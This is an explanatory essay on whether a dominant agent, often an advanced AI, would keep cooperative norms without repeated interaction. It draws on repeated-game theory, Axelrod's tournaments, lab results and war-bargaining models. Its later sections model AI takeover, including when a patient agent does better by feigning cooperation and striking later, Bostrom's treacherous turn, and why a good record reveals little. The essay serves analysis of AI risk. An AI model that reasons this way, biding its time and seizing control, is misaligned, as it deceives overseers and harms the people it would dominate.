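# Would a single dominant agent develop or need cooperative norms without repeated interaction?

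## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Many explanations of human cooperation in economics, biology and moral philosophy start with people who will meet again. For example, two traders might come to the same market every week. Either could pass off bad goods today, but next week the other would refuse to trade, cheat in return, or warn the rest of the market. Honest dealing is more profitable because the relationship is worth more than any one swindle. In time, the traders may also come to see honesty as the normal way to trade, and to think badly of anyone who cheats.

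The second case is an agent that can seize everything in one move. It might be a person or a state, though in much of the recent literature it is an advanced artificial intelligence. After that move, nobody can refuse it anything or hold it to account for what it did. How much of the explanation that fits the traders still applies to such an agent? It might develop rules of restraint and mutual help anyway, keep the ones it already had, or do well without any. Several terms need defining first, because some have a technical sense that differs from the everyday one.

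### Games, payoffs and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as any situation in which at least one agent can do best by its own standards only by anticipating how others will respond. The agents in a game are called players. A strategy is a plan for what a player will do in response to anything the others might do, and a payoff is a number showing how highly a player ranks an outcome.

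Payoffs measure utility, the thing an agent maximises, which need not be money or pleasure. Many theorists follow the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 redefined utility as whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to make more probable. Under that definition, a person, a bee, a firm and a country can all count as agents. A goal-maximising agent chooses the available action it expects to serve its goals best. The goals need not be selfish, so an agent that maximises the number of hospital beds fits the definition as well as a miser does.

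The same entry distinguishes acting on a passive world from acting on a world that reacts. Someone who wants to kick a rock down a hill need only consider its mass and the slope. Someone who wants to kick a person down the hill must also consider that the person may dodge or kick back, unless they are unconscious or tied up. Similarly, an agent that has disabled everyone else can treat them more like terrain than like players, and its choices may no longer be moves in a game. A monopoly that sells to many small customers is a milder example. No customer buys enough to have any leverage, so the firm can work out its most profitable price without game theory, but it must still account for how much people will buy at that price. A dominant agent might likewise care a great deal about what others do while having nothing to fear from them.

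The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), most writers credit its discovery to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who ran an experiment with it in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, each tempted to confess and send the other to jail. The entry also includes a story about two people swapping caps, which is closer to the example of the traders. Suppose each trader has goods that he values at 1 and wants the other's goods, which he values at 3. Each must decide whether to hand over his goods without knowing what the other will do. If both hand over their goods, each ends up with 3, and if both keep them, each stays at 1. If only one hands over his goods, he has nothing and the other has 4.

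The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Handing over is "cooperating" and keeping is "defecting". A common version, which appears in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, raises the payoff for defecting while the other player cooperates to 5 and keeps the other payoffs the same.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
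| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting whatever B does, so defection is A's dominant strategy, and the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A player who switched to cooperation alone would fall from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting.

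The order of the four payoffs creates the dilemma. The temptation to defect (5) is greater than the reward for mutual cooperation (3), which is greater than the punishment for mutual defection (1), which is greater than the payoff for an exploited cooperator (0). Some definitions also require the reward to be at least the average of the highest and lowest payoffs. Here that average is 2.5, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would do worse than two who always cooperated.

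The dilemma can arise even between unselfish players. Two charities with different causes can face it if each serves its own cause best by undercutting the other. But the dilemma requires both sides to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and an agent strong enough to take what it wants may not. If that agent would end up with more through open conflict than through a fair exchange, it faces no dilemma, though its choice is bad for the other side.

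In a one-shot game, the players meet once, and no later dealings depend on what they did. In a repeated game, the same players meet again and can reward or punish past moves, which is why repetition can support cooperation. The distinction is nearly as old as the prisoner's dilemma. In the 1950 experiment, two colleagues of Flood and Dresher played a hundred rounds and did not always defect. The mathematician John Nash commented that this did not show defection to be irrational in a one-shot game. He also distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games with no fixed end. The traders are in a repeated game with no fixed end. The agent that can seize everything is at most in a one-shot game, or in the last round of a long one.

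### Dominant agents, singletons and decisive advantages

A dominant agent is one that no other agent or coalition can effectively resist or punish. The term is unrelated to a dominant strategy, which even the weakest player may have. Writers sometimes treat two related terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom as synonyms.

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine would all qualify, so a singleton need not be a tyranny. It can contain many independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does,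 and one run by a machine might limit itself to a few tasks, such as guaranteeing security, that its inhabitants would hardly notice.

One of Bostrom's examples of a singleton has no ruler. He imagines a moral code with a rule that followers should favour one another. If enough agents adopted it and could monitor and enforce compliance, it would be in the holdouts' interest to join, and the code might become universal. If it were also detailed enough to coordinate the whole world, it would be a singleton. The cooperative norms would come first and the singleton would consist of them, so there is little point in asking whether it would develop any. The question is worth asking about a narrower class of singletons, in which one agent with its own goals is in charge.

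In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The term describes a lead, regardless of what the holder then does with it. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, whether an advantage is decisive depends on the holder's situation. A technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, since a dominator has to be safe from attack both now and later.

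There are few clear historical examples. In an online discussion of the term that KatjaGrace (2014) opened in *Superintelligence 7*, one reader suggested that the United States may have held such an advantage when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would hardly have collapsed after losing a few cities. Nobody can settle this by experiment, and if even a nuclear monopoly is a doubtful case, arguments about dominant agents have to rely on theory and on analogies with weaker powers.

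A third reader in the same discussion objected to the idea that an agent that forms a singleton must be an egoist. An agent whose goals concerned only other people, and who wanted above all to prevent murder and torture, would also find it useful to stay in ultimate control. The objection seems right, because dominance determines what an agent can get away with but not what it wants.

Not every treacherous agent is after dominance, either. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, argued that an AI which turned on its creators might only be trying to act more autonomously, or to get into a position from which it could defeat takeover attempts by stronger AIs. He proposed a lower threshold, major strategic advantage, for a lead big enough to threaten human society with catastrophe. An agent that had reached only this threshold could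 do terrible harm and still have rivals who could hit back. Part of the traders' reasoning would continue to apply to it. (Whether even a fully dominant agent is really single, with no helpers or parts of itself to keep in line, is a further matter.)

### Cooperation, norms, altruism and ethics

People who call an AI "cooperative" or "moral" tend to conflate four properties, and an agent can have any one of them without the others.

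Cooperation is behaviour. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes it as agents finding ways to improve their joint welfare. It requires no affection or shared rule; two traders are cooperating even if each deals honestly only to keep the other's business next week. Cooperation can also harm outsiders, as when companies form a cartel to fix prices. Dafoe and colleagues warn that skill at cooperating can be used to exclude others, and that some cooperative abilities are close to coercive ones.

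The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, which social pressure and sanctions typically keep in place. A norm is more than a regular pattern of behaviour. The encyclopedia's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does but would do whatever they expected of others. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that people follow a social norm on condition that they believe others follow it and think they ought to follow it too.

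A norm can exist even where almost nobody is seen obeying it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunters among the Ik, a people of Uganda, hunted alone so that no one could claim a share of the catch, and made an effort to avoid receiving gifts. They were evading a norm of reciprocity, which would have been unnecessary if the norm had lost its force.

On Bicchieri's account, following a social norm depends on what other members of one's group do and expect. A dominant agent has no equals, so it may have no such group. It could still adopt a policy and stick to it, but the policy would be a social norm only if the agent belonged to a group whose expectations influenced it. That group might include the people it rules.

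Altruism is concern for others for their own sake. A ruler could care deeply about his subjects yet follow no rule that they share and never bargain with them. The calculating traders, by contrast, deal fairly every week without this concern for each other.

Ethics is about what people ought to do, as distinct from what they do or feel, or what their neighbours enforce. Some norms are plainly bad, such as those that discriminate against women and minorities. Morality also does not always require altruism, meaning benefiting others at one's own expense. So a dominant agent could have norms that do not lead it to treat anyone well, and it might not act on any obligations it had.

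### Three questions and three periods

Whether a dominant agent would "have" cooperative norms is really three questions.

One question is whether a dominant agent that started without cooperative norms would adopt them because they served its goals. For people, one leading hypothesis is that cooperative norms emerge in close-knit groups whose members deal with each other continually. A dominant agent is in nearly the opposite position, so the absence of repeated interaction should matter most for this question.

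Another question is whether norms acquired earlier would last. A norm can persist for different reasons than it began, and people keep up many norms that are inefficient or widely disliked. Whether a norm lasts depends largely on how the agent holds it. The sociologist Talcott Parsons thought that people internalise norms in childhood until they want to conform for its own sake and outside sanctions play no part. A norm held that way could survive even if nobody were left to punish a breach, whereas one held on Bicchieri's conditions would lose its support once the agent stopped caring what others expected. Parsons's theory has not fared especially well as a general account of people, who often act more on what they think others expect than on what they themselves believe is right. How well it might fit an artificial agent is a separate question.

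The last question is whether norms would be needed, which depends on what they would be needed for. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, argued that people who cannot trust each other's promises should accept a ruler with the power to punish anyone who breaks one. The ruler's force then does for the subjects much of what norms might otherwise have done. Bostrom likewise holds that the one property all singletons share is the ability to solve global coordination problems. A dominant agent might therefore keep order among everyone else without being bound by any norm itself. But Bostrom also observes that when a single state goes bad, its neighbours may overtake it or intervene, and its people may leave. None of that can happen to a bad singleton, so even if the agent has no use for norms, its own restraint may be the only protection its subjects have.

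The answers may also differ before, during and after a takeover, the process by which an agent gains control and removes the others' ability to retaliate. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, surveys what experts predict. Among those who expect humans to lose control of advanced AI, some foresee one system that behaves cooperatively and then suddenly takes over, while others foresee people gradually handing control to AI systems across the economy, politics and social life. A sudden takeover would be a single decision, but a gradual one could last for years, and nobody might be able to tell when resistance stopped being possible. The paper also describes a camp that expects AI to leave the existing order broadly intact, with no actor able to prevail over all the others. If that camp is right, no takeover will occur, and the question of what would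 follow one remains hypothetical.

Before a takeover, others can still refuse the agent, expose it or stop it, so it has the same reasons to behave well as the traders have. Its good conduct in this period is weak evidence of how it will behave later, because an agent that is biding its time could act exactly like one with sincere norms. The traders' reasons are weakest at the takeover itself, because nobody can punish it in a later round. Afterwards the agent has no retaliation to fear, but it also has one less motive for harming others. In Hobbes's account, even decent people may strike first because each suspects that the other is about to, and an agent that nobody can threaten has no need to do this.

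## Why does repeated interaction make cooperation pay?

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the dominant strategy, and it earns a player 1 or 2 points more than cooperation would. A promise to cooperate doesn't change this, because breaking it brings the same gain. Repetition doesn't change the payoffs in each round, but it means the other player's next move can depend on this one, so a player who defects now may earn less in later rounds.

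### How much the future has to matter

The payoffs are T, the temptation to defect (5); R, the reward for mutual cooperation (3); P, the punishment for mutual defection (1); and S, the exploited cooperator's payoff (0). Suppose both players use grim trigger, a strategy in which each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) uses this strategy to work out when cooperation is worthwhile, because no other strategy punishes a defection more severely.

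Whether repeated interaction makes cooperation worthwhile depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points today, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81. δ can reflect impatience or the chance that there will be a next round. Either way, one point in every round forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ) points today, which is 10 points when δ is 0.9.

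A player who keeps cooperating gets R in every round. A player who defects gets T once and then P in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what a defector gains immediately, here 2 points. The bottom is that gain plus what the defector loses in each later round, here 2 + 2. The threshold is therefore 2/4, or 0.5.

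If δ is 0.3, cooperating forever is worth 3/0.7, or about 4.3 points. Defecting is worth 5 now plus 0.3/0.7 later, or about 5.4, so a player should defect. If δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting is worth 5 + 9 = 14, so a player should cooperate. The payoffs within each round are the same in both cases, but future rounds count for more in the second.

Defecting later does not change the comparison, because a game with no fixed end looks the same from every round. The threat is also credible, because once one player has started to defect forever, the other gets 1 per round by defecting too and 0 by cooperating. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a prisoner's dilemma that also has a threshold of one half. Below the threshold, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round,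 but at the threshold there are many others.

### Why cooperation is possible but not certain

The folk theorem generalises this result. A player's reservation value is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, this value is 1, because any player can guarantee at least that much by defecting. Under the theorem, if the players are patient enough, any achievable set of average payoffs that gives each player more than their reservation value can result from an equilibrium.

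Some punishments also hurt the player who carries them out, so players might be tempted to let an offender off. Fudenberg and Maskin deal with this by having players punish anyone who fails to punish, and anyone who fails to punish that person, and so on. With two players, this always works if they are sufficiently patient. With more than two, Fudenberg and Maskin need a technical condition that lets the group reward those who carry out the punishment.

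Mutual cooperation is only one of the outcomes the theorem allows. Defecting in every round is an equilibrium at any discount factor, since nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. There are also unfair equilibria. Suppose that B always cooperates while A defects in every other round, and that both switch to permanent defection if either departs from this pattern. A then averages 4 points per round and B averages 1.5, which is still more than the 1 he would get from permanent defection. At a discount factor of 0.9, neither player can gain by breaking the pattern.

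The economist Jean Tirole called this abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". Patient players can sustain almost any outcome, so the theory cannot predict that they will treat each other well. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what they expect of each other, and a shared norm might supply those expectations. Repetition explains why such a norm could be stable, but it doesn't explain why the norm would be fair.

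### What happens when everyone knows the last round

The calculation so far assumes there is always a chance of another round. Now suppose both players know the game will last exactly 100 rounds. In round 100, nothing they do can affect later play, so both defect. In round 99, they know they will both defect in round 100 whatever happens, so they gain nothing by cooperating and defect then too. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and every round before it. By this argument, called backward induction, two rational players defect from the start, even though each would have earned three times as much if both had cooperated throughout.

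People do not usually play like this. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, noted that players in experiments often cooperate for at least some time, and asked whether rational self-interest could explain it. They found that a small doubt about the other player is enough. Suppose A is an ordinary rational player, but B thinks there is a slight chance that A can only play tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If A defects while B is cooperating, B learns that A is not limited to tit for tat, and both will defect until the end. So while many rounds remain, A does better by playing tit for tat, and B does better by cooperating.

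Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 10% chance that A is a tit-for-tat player, their formula limits defection to at most the last 63 rounds, whether the game has a hundred rounds or a million. This result excludes equilibria that both players would swap for another. They add that the limit is loose, so the period with defection could be much shorter.

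Even if B knows that A is an ordinary rational player, A will still imitate tit for tat as long as A is not sure that B knows. B will pretend to be fooled because B gains from it. Uncertainty about the length of the game can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough.

Not every doubt has this effect. Kreps and colleagues also consider players who might enjoy mutual cooperation. If there is doubt about only one player, both defect throughout. Doubt about both makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

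In the tit-for-tat model, a rational player A cooperates to hide that it is not committed to tit-for-tat, and it stops when it has too little left to gain from hiding this. A takeover would resemble the last round of such a game, except that the agent could choose when that round happened.

### Axelrod's tournaments and their lessons

To find out how to play the repeated game well, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play it against each other. The entrants in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) were mainly experts in game theory. Each of the 14 programs played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the program with the most total points won. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would get 600 points each,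 and two that always defected would get 200 each.

Tit for tat, the simplest program in the tournament, won with an average of 504 points per match. According to the Axelrod library's *Tournaments*, Anatol Rapoport wrote it. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they never defected first. The lowest-scoring of the eight averaged 472 points, compared with 401 for the best of the other programs.

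*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) describes Axelrod's second tournament, which tit for tat also won. The 62 entrants knew the results of the first and could design their programs accordingly. Match lengths were now random, which made it harder to plan a defection for the last round.

Axelrod credited tit for tat's success to four qualities. It avoided needless conflict by never defecting first, discouraged exploitation by retaliating immediately, resumed cooperation as soon as the other program did, and was simple enough for the other program to work out. Tit for tat never outscored its opponent in any match, because it could not defect more often than its opponent did, but it scored well enough across many matches to win overall.

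Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) show in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that many readers' conclusion that tit for tat was the best way to play depended on how Axelrod had set up the contest. (The lead author is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted tit for tat.) Using the scores from the first tournament, they divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways, with the winner of each group going through to a final. Tit for tat won 11% of these contests, while two other nice programs won 30% and 25%.

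Tit for tat won Axelrod's tournament partly because it did unusually well against two programs that he called "kingmakers". It scored 597 points against one of them, while the nice program in eighth place scored only 194. A format that gave those matches less weight produced a different winner. Counting matches won instead of points would have put tit for tat last. Rapoport and colleagues also cite another researcher's long series of simulations, in which different payoffs produced different winners.

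These corrections weaken the case for tit for tat more than the case for niceness, since nice programs won 99.7% of the re-run contests. But the results are evidence about how to deal with equals, because all the programs in these tournaments had the same powers. Any program could respond to a defection by defecting, which limited its opponent to 1 point per round, and no program could remove another from the game.

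### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters cannot make people play forever, but they can determine at random after each round whether the game continues. The probability of continuing then serves as the discount factor. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan first used this method in 1978 and found that this probability had only a modest effect on cooperation. But their subjects played against a programmed opponent and had little opportunity to learn from experience.

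Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2018 survey in the *Journal of Economic Literature* pools later experiments in which people played many repeated games, usually with a new partner for each one. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the data, which cover 157,170 choices by 2,415 people, to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round under Roth and Murnighan's payoffs. The later rows of the table are therefore fitted rates, not direct counts.

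| | Continuation probability 0.105 | Continuation probability 0.5 | Continuation probability 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan's experiment | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Later experiments, first game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Later experiments, seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Later experiments, fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Newcomers cooperate fairly often whatever the chance of another round. They learn to defect when the game is likely to end soon and to cooperate when it is likely to continue. By the fifteenth game, cooperation rates in the shortest and longest games differ by 61 percentage points, compared with 14 in the first. About two thirds of the choices come from Dal Bó and Fréchette's own experiments, but the two economists report that the main results hold without this data.

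The grim-trigger condition also predicts behavior fairly well. By the fifteenth game, people cooperated in 53% of first rounds if the condition for cooperation held and in 17% if it did not. But cooperation was far from universal even when the condition held, and rates differed widely between games in which cooperation was an equilibrium. One reason is that the condition leaves out S, the payoff for cooperating while the other player defects, which matters to anyone unsure of what the other player will do.

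Economists account for this worry by asking whether grim trigger would still be the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to follow it or to always defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this requirement raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. Many people defect even above the higher threshold, and Dal Bó and Fréchette find high rates of cooperation only when conditions strongly favour it.

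Their survey also covers the motives behind cooperation. In one experiment, players could choose a separate action to apply if the current round turned out to be the last. They defected more often in these last-round choices, and few cooperated even when they learned that the other player was cooperating. In another study, most players said their main aim was to earn the most points in the long run. People's generosity in a separate money-sharing task predicted their cooperation only in games where cooperation could not be an equilibrium. Much of the cooperation in these experiments therefore seems intended to secure the other player's future cooperation, which people have little reason to do when no rounds remain.

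### What has to be true for the threat to work

*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys theoretical models in which the extent of cooperation depends on who meets whom, what they know and which rewards and punishments are feasible. For two parties who rely on reciprocity, this means they must meet again, recognise each other, observe what the other did, and be able to impose a loss that matters.

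The discount factor already covers the first condition, since a low chance of meeting again has the same effect as impatience. Recognition matters because a threat to punish defectors works only if others can identify them. A trader who returns to the market under a new name leaves his bad record behind unless others recognize him. In the laboratory, experimenters avoid this problem by keeping each pair together until their game ends.

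Players may notice a defection only after several rounds. Suppose a defector collects 5 points per round until the other player notices, and 1 per round after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation is still the better choice if the other player notices after six rounds, but not if it takes seven. Delays can also affect a whole group. In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, the computer scientist Conitzer describes work with Catherine Moon on networks in which news of a defection takes time to spread. Their experiments on random networks showed a sharp transition between complete cooperation and complete defection.

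Conitzer also gives an example in which cooperation depends on who holds which role. Two people sit on the same two committees, and each committee has a chair. Given the payoffs in the example, repetition can sustain cooperation across the two committees if each person chairs one, but not if the same person chairs both. It also cannot sustain cooperation in either committee alone. Presumably, when each person chairs one committee, each has something to lose in the committee that the other chairs.

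A large difference in power removes that mutual exposure. Suppose the stronger side still gets 3 points per round from cooperating and 5 in the round when it first defects, but the weaker side's punishment hurts it less and less. The table's totals use a discount factor of 0.9, so cooperating forever is always worth 30 points.

| Stronger side's payoff per round under punishment | Discount factor needed for cooperation | Value of defecting at 0.9 |
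|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 23 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 27.5 |
| 3 | none below 1 | 32 |
| 5 | none | 50 |

In the fourth row, punishment leaves the stronger side as well off as cooperation did. It keeps the 2 extra points from its first defection and loses nothing afterwards, so it should defect however much it values the future. In the last row, it can take 5 points per round whatever the weaker side does. Its reservation value is therefore 5, and under the folk theorem there is no equilibrium in which it accepts 3. The advantage of taking over cooperating grows with patience, from 20 points at a discount factor of 0.9 to 200 points at 0.99. Repetition alone gives such an agent no reason to cooperate.

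## What changes when one side can end the game?

An agent that can take 5 points per round whatever the weaker side does has already won, but few agents start in that position. Most would first have to beat or outwit others who can still resist, and they might fail. In the ordinary repeated game, a player can cheat the other but can't remove them, so both return for the next round with the same powers. If one player can try to remove the other permanently, patience no longer favours cooperation in the same way.

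### A gamble for permanent control

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the literature. An agent gets R = 3 points per round while it cooperates with others. In any round, it can instead attempt a takeover, which succeeds with probability p. If the takeover succeeds, the agent gets W points in that round and every later one. If it fails, the agent gets L points per round from then on, perhaps because the others have locked it up or dismantled it. Either way, the agent loses C points once, for whatever it uses up or loses in the struggle.

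As in the ordinary repeated game, permanent cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ). An attack is worth

[pW + (1 − p)L]/(1 − δ) − C.

The agent does better by attacking if this is more than R/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives pW + (1 − p)L − (1 − δ)C > R, and solving for p gives

p > [R − L + (1 − δ)C]/(W − L).

The numerator is what the agent gives up in each round if it fails, plus the cost of the attack spread over all future rounds. The denominator is the difference between winning and losing. The table uses W = 10, L = 0 and C = 20.

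| Discount factor | Value of permanent cooperation | Value of a successful takeover | Value of a failed takeover | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 0 | −20 | above 1 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 80 | −20 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 980 | −20 | 0.32 |

At a discount factor of 0.5, the formula gives 1.3, so the agent should not attack even if it is certain to win, because it would give up 20 points for control worth 20. At 0.9 it should attack if it has a better than even chance of winning, and at 0.99 a chance of about one in three is enough. The agent gives up the same number of points to attack in all three rows, but control is worth more to an agent that values later rounds more. As the discount factor approaches 1, the points given up have less and less effect on the threshold, which approaches 0.3.

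The folk theorem assumes that the same game continues whatever the players do. A successful takeover ends that game by removing the people who would punish a defection, and a patient agent then has a long time to benefit. Patience can therefore favor defection here without contradicting the theorem.

### Why a patient agent might wait

Besides attacking now or cooperating forever, the agent could cooperate now and attack later. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an attack has a 0.6 chance of success today and a 0.9 chance in the next round. Attacking today is worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 points. Waiting earns 3 points today and allows an attack worth 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70 points in the next round. After discounting, that attack is worth 63 points today, so waiting is worth 66 in total. The agent should therefore cooperate today, even though attacking today is better than cooperating forever,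 which is worth 30.

A much smaller improvement would be enough. With these payoffs, an agent with a 0.6 chance should wait if its chance will rise by more than about one percentage point by the next round. Waiting is also risky, since the others might discover the plan and disarm the agent. But if being disarmed leaves the agent with nothing from the next round on, that risk would have to be above 41% for attacking today to be better. Attacking today is also better if the agent's chance is about to fall from 0.6 to 0.4, because attacking is still worth 40 points, while waiting is worth 30.

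In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the resulting behaviour a treacherous turn. An AI cooperates while it is weak, perhaps more reliably as it becomes more intelligent, and strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win. Its developers might relax their precautions as its record improves, when they should be tightening them.

How strongly a good record suggests sincere norms depends on how often an agent that is biding its time would give itself away. An observer might initially think an agent is equally likely to be sincere or to be biding its time. If both kinds of agent always cooperate while they are weak, the observer learns nothing from a hundred rounds of cooperation. If an agent that is biding its time gives itself away in 1% of rounds, a clean record over a hundred rounds raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to about 73%.

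The agent's behaviour would be more informative when it believes it can win and does not expect its chances to improve. At a 0.9 chance of success, an agent that keeps cooperating forever gives up 40 points, and a sincere norm might explain why. But a real opportunity is too dangerous to offer as a test, and an intelligent agent might recognise a fake one.

### Why the two sides may not reach a deal

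The weaker side could try to make an attack unattractive by offering the agent more than 3 points per round. Suppose the total to divide is the 10 points that a ruler would get. At a discount factor of 0.9, an attack is worth the same to the agent as a steady income of 10p − 2 points per round, where p is its chance of success. The agent should therefore accept 4 points per round if p is 0.6, and 7 if p is 0.9. If it is certain to win, it should accept 8, because fighting would lose it as much as the remaining 2 points are worth. The weaker side would also rather give up these points than fight.

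Political scientists have the same puzzle about war. Fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually a division that both would prefer to war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, discusses two reasons they may fail to agree on it. One is that each side has information the other lacks, for example about its own strength, and has reason to bluff. The other is a commitment problem: neither side can trust the other to keep the deal.

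Ignorance does not seem to explain every war. Powell cites James Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war, the fighters on each side usually have an accurate idea of what the other side can do. Yet of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Dafoe and colleagues, who bring this literature into AI research, point out that better information would not solve the prisoner's dilemma either, because the players already know everything about the game. They could cooperate if one of them could bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other did.

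The problem is worst when power is shifting. In the example, the weaker side might agree to give the agent 4 points per round forever. But once the agent's chance of winning rises to 0.9, it will want 7, and nothing makes it keep to the old terms. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, describes the same problem between states. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept that promise. But both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, so the declining state may start a war while it still can.

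Powell gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Let B be the present value of everything the two sides have to divide, and let M₁ and M₂ be what each could secure by fighting now. If side 1 could secure M₁′ by fighting in the next round, bargaining fails when

δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂).

If side 1's power is growing by more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace, side 1 cannot credibly offer side 2 anything worth as much as fighting now. Suppose that war destroys a fifth of all future benefits and both sides are very patient. Side 2 should then attack if side 1's chance of victory is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half of the benefits, no shift in power is large enough to justify attacking.

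The same mechanism applies when striking first gives a large advantage. A side that talks instead of attacking gives the other side a chance to attack first, which shifts power to that other side just as economic growth or a new weapon might. An agent whose takeover depended on surprise would therefore be dangerous even if its underlying strength stayed constant, and its opponents would also have a reason to move early.

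Slow changes in strength have a different result. Powell describes a model, studied by Fearon, in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. If each small gain in territory brings only a small gain in strength, the states never fight. Instead, one state makes a series of demands, each just small enough that the other would rather give in than go to war. In a simple case where a state's chance of victory equals its share of the territory, this continues until the other state has nothing left.

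Fighting can break out in this model if one piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, gives whoever gains it a sudden jump in strength. Powell adds that if war destroys a fixed share of the benefits, the jump must be fairly large to make fighting certain. A gradual takeover by an AI might therefore never involve an attack, since there might be no single concession worth fighting over, but the weaker side would be no safer in the end.

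### When a longer future leads to more conflict

In the takeover model, patience favours attack because W is so much larger than R. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) reach a similar conclusion about war in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*. Two sides may have good short-run reasons to settle peacefully. But if doing better than an opponent today also means doing better tomorrow, the rewards of winning a war compound, and a side that settles gives up the chance of a permanent advantage.

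*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) presents a model of this kind and tests it in a laboratory. Two equally strong sides compete for a prize in every round. They can divide it peacefully, but neither trusts the other to disarm, so both must keep paying for arms. Or either side can start a conflict that destroys part of the prize and eliminates the loser. The winner gets the whole prize from then on and no longer needs arms.

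Conflict is the better choice in this model if the discount factor is above

D/(A + D),

where D is the value that conflict destroys and A is what the two sides together spend on arms in each round. The destruction happens only once, but an armed peace has to be paid for in every round. This gives even a side that expects only an equal chance of winning a reason to fight, provided it is patient enough.

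The experiment involved 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each match, two students competed for 100 points per round, and each paid a 30-point fee that stood for arms. If both chose to split the points, each kept 20 per round for as long as the match lasted. If either chose to "flip", the computer picked a winner at random. The flip destroyed 30 points, so in the first round the winner got 40 and the loser lost 30. In any later rounds, the winner got all 100 points without paying a fee, and the loser got nothing. The instructions used neutral language and did not mention war.

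With these numbers, D is 30 and A is 60, so the threshold is one third. McBride and Skaperdas used continuation probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.75, with 384 choices at each. Dal Bó had used the same probabilities in an earlier experiment on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that a longer future led to more cooperation.

| | No further rounds | Continuation probability 0.5 | Continuation probability 0.75 |
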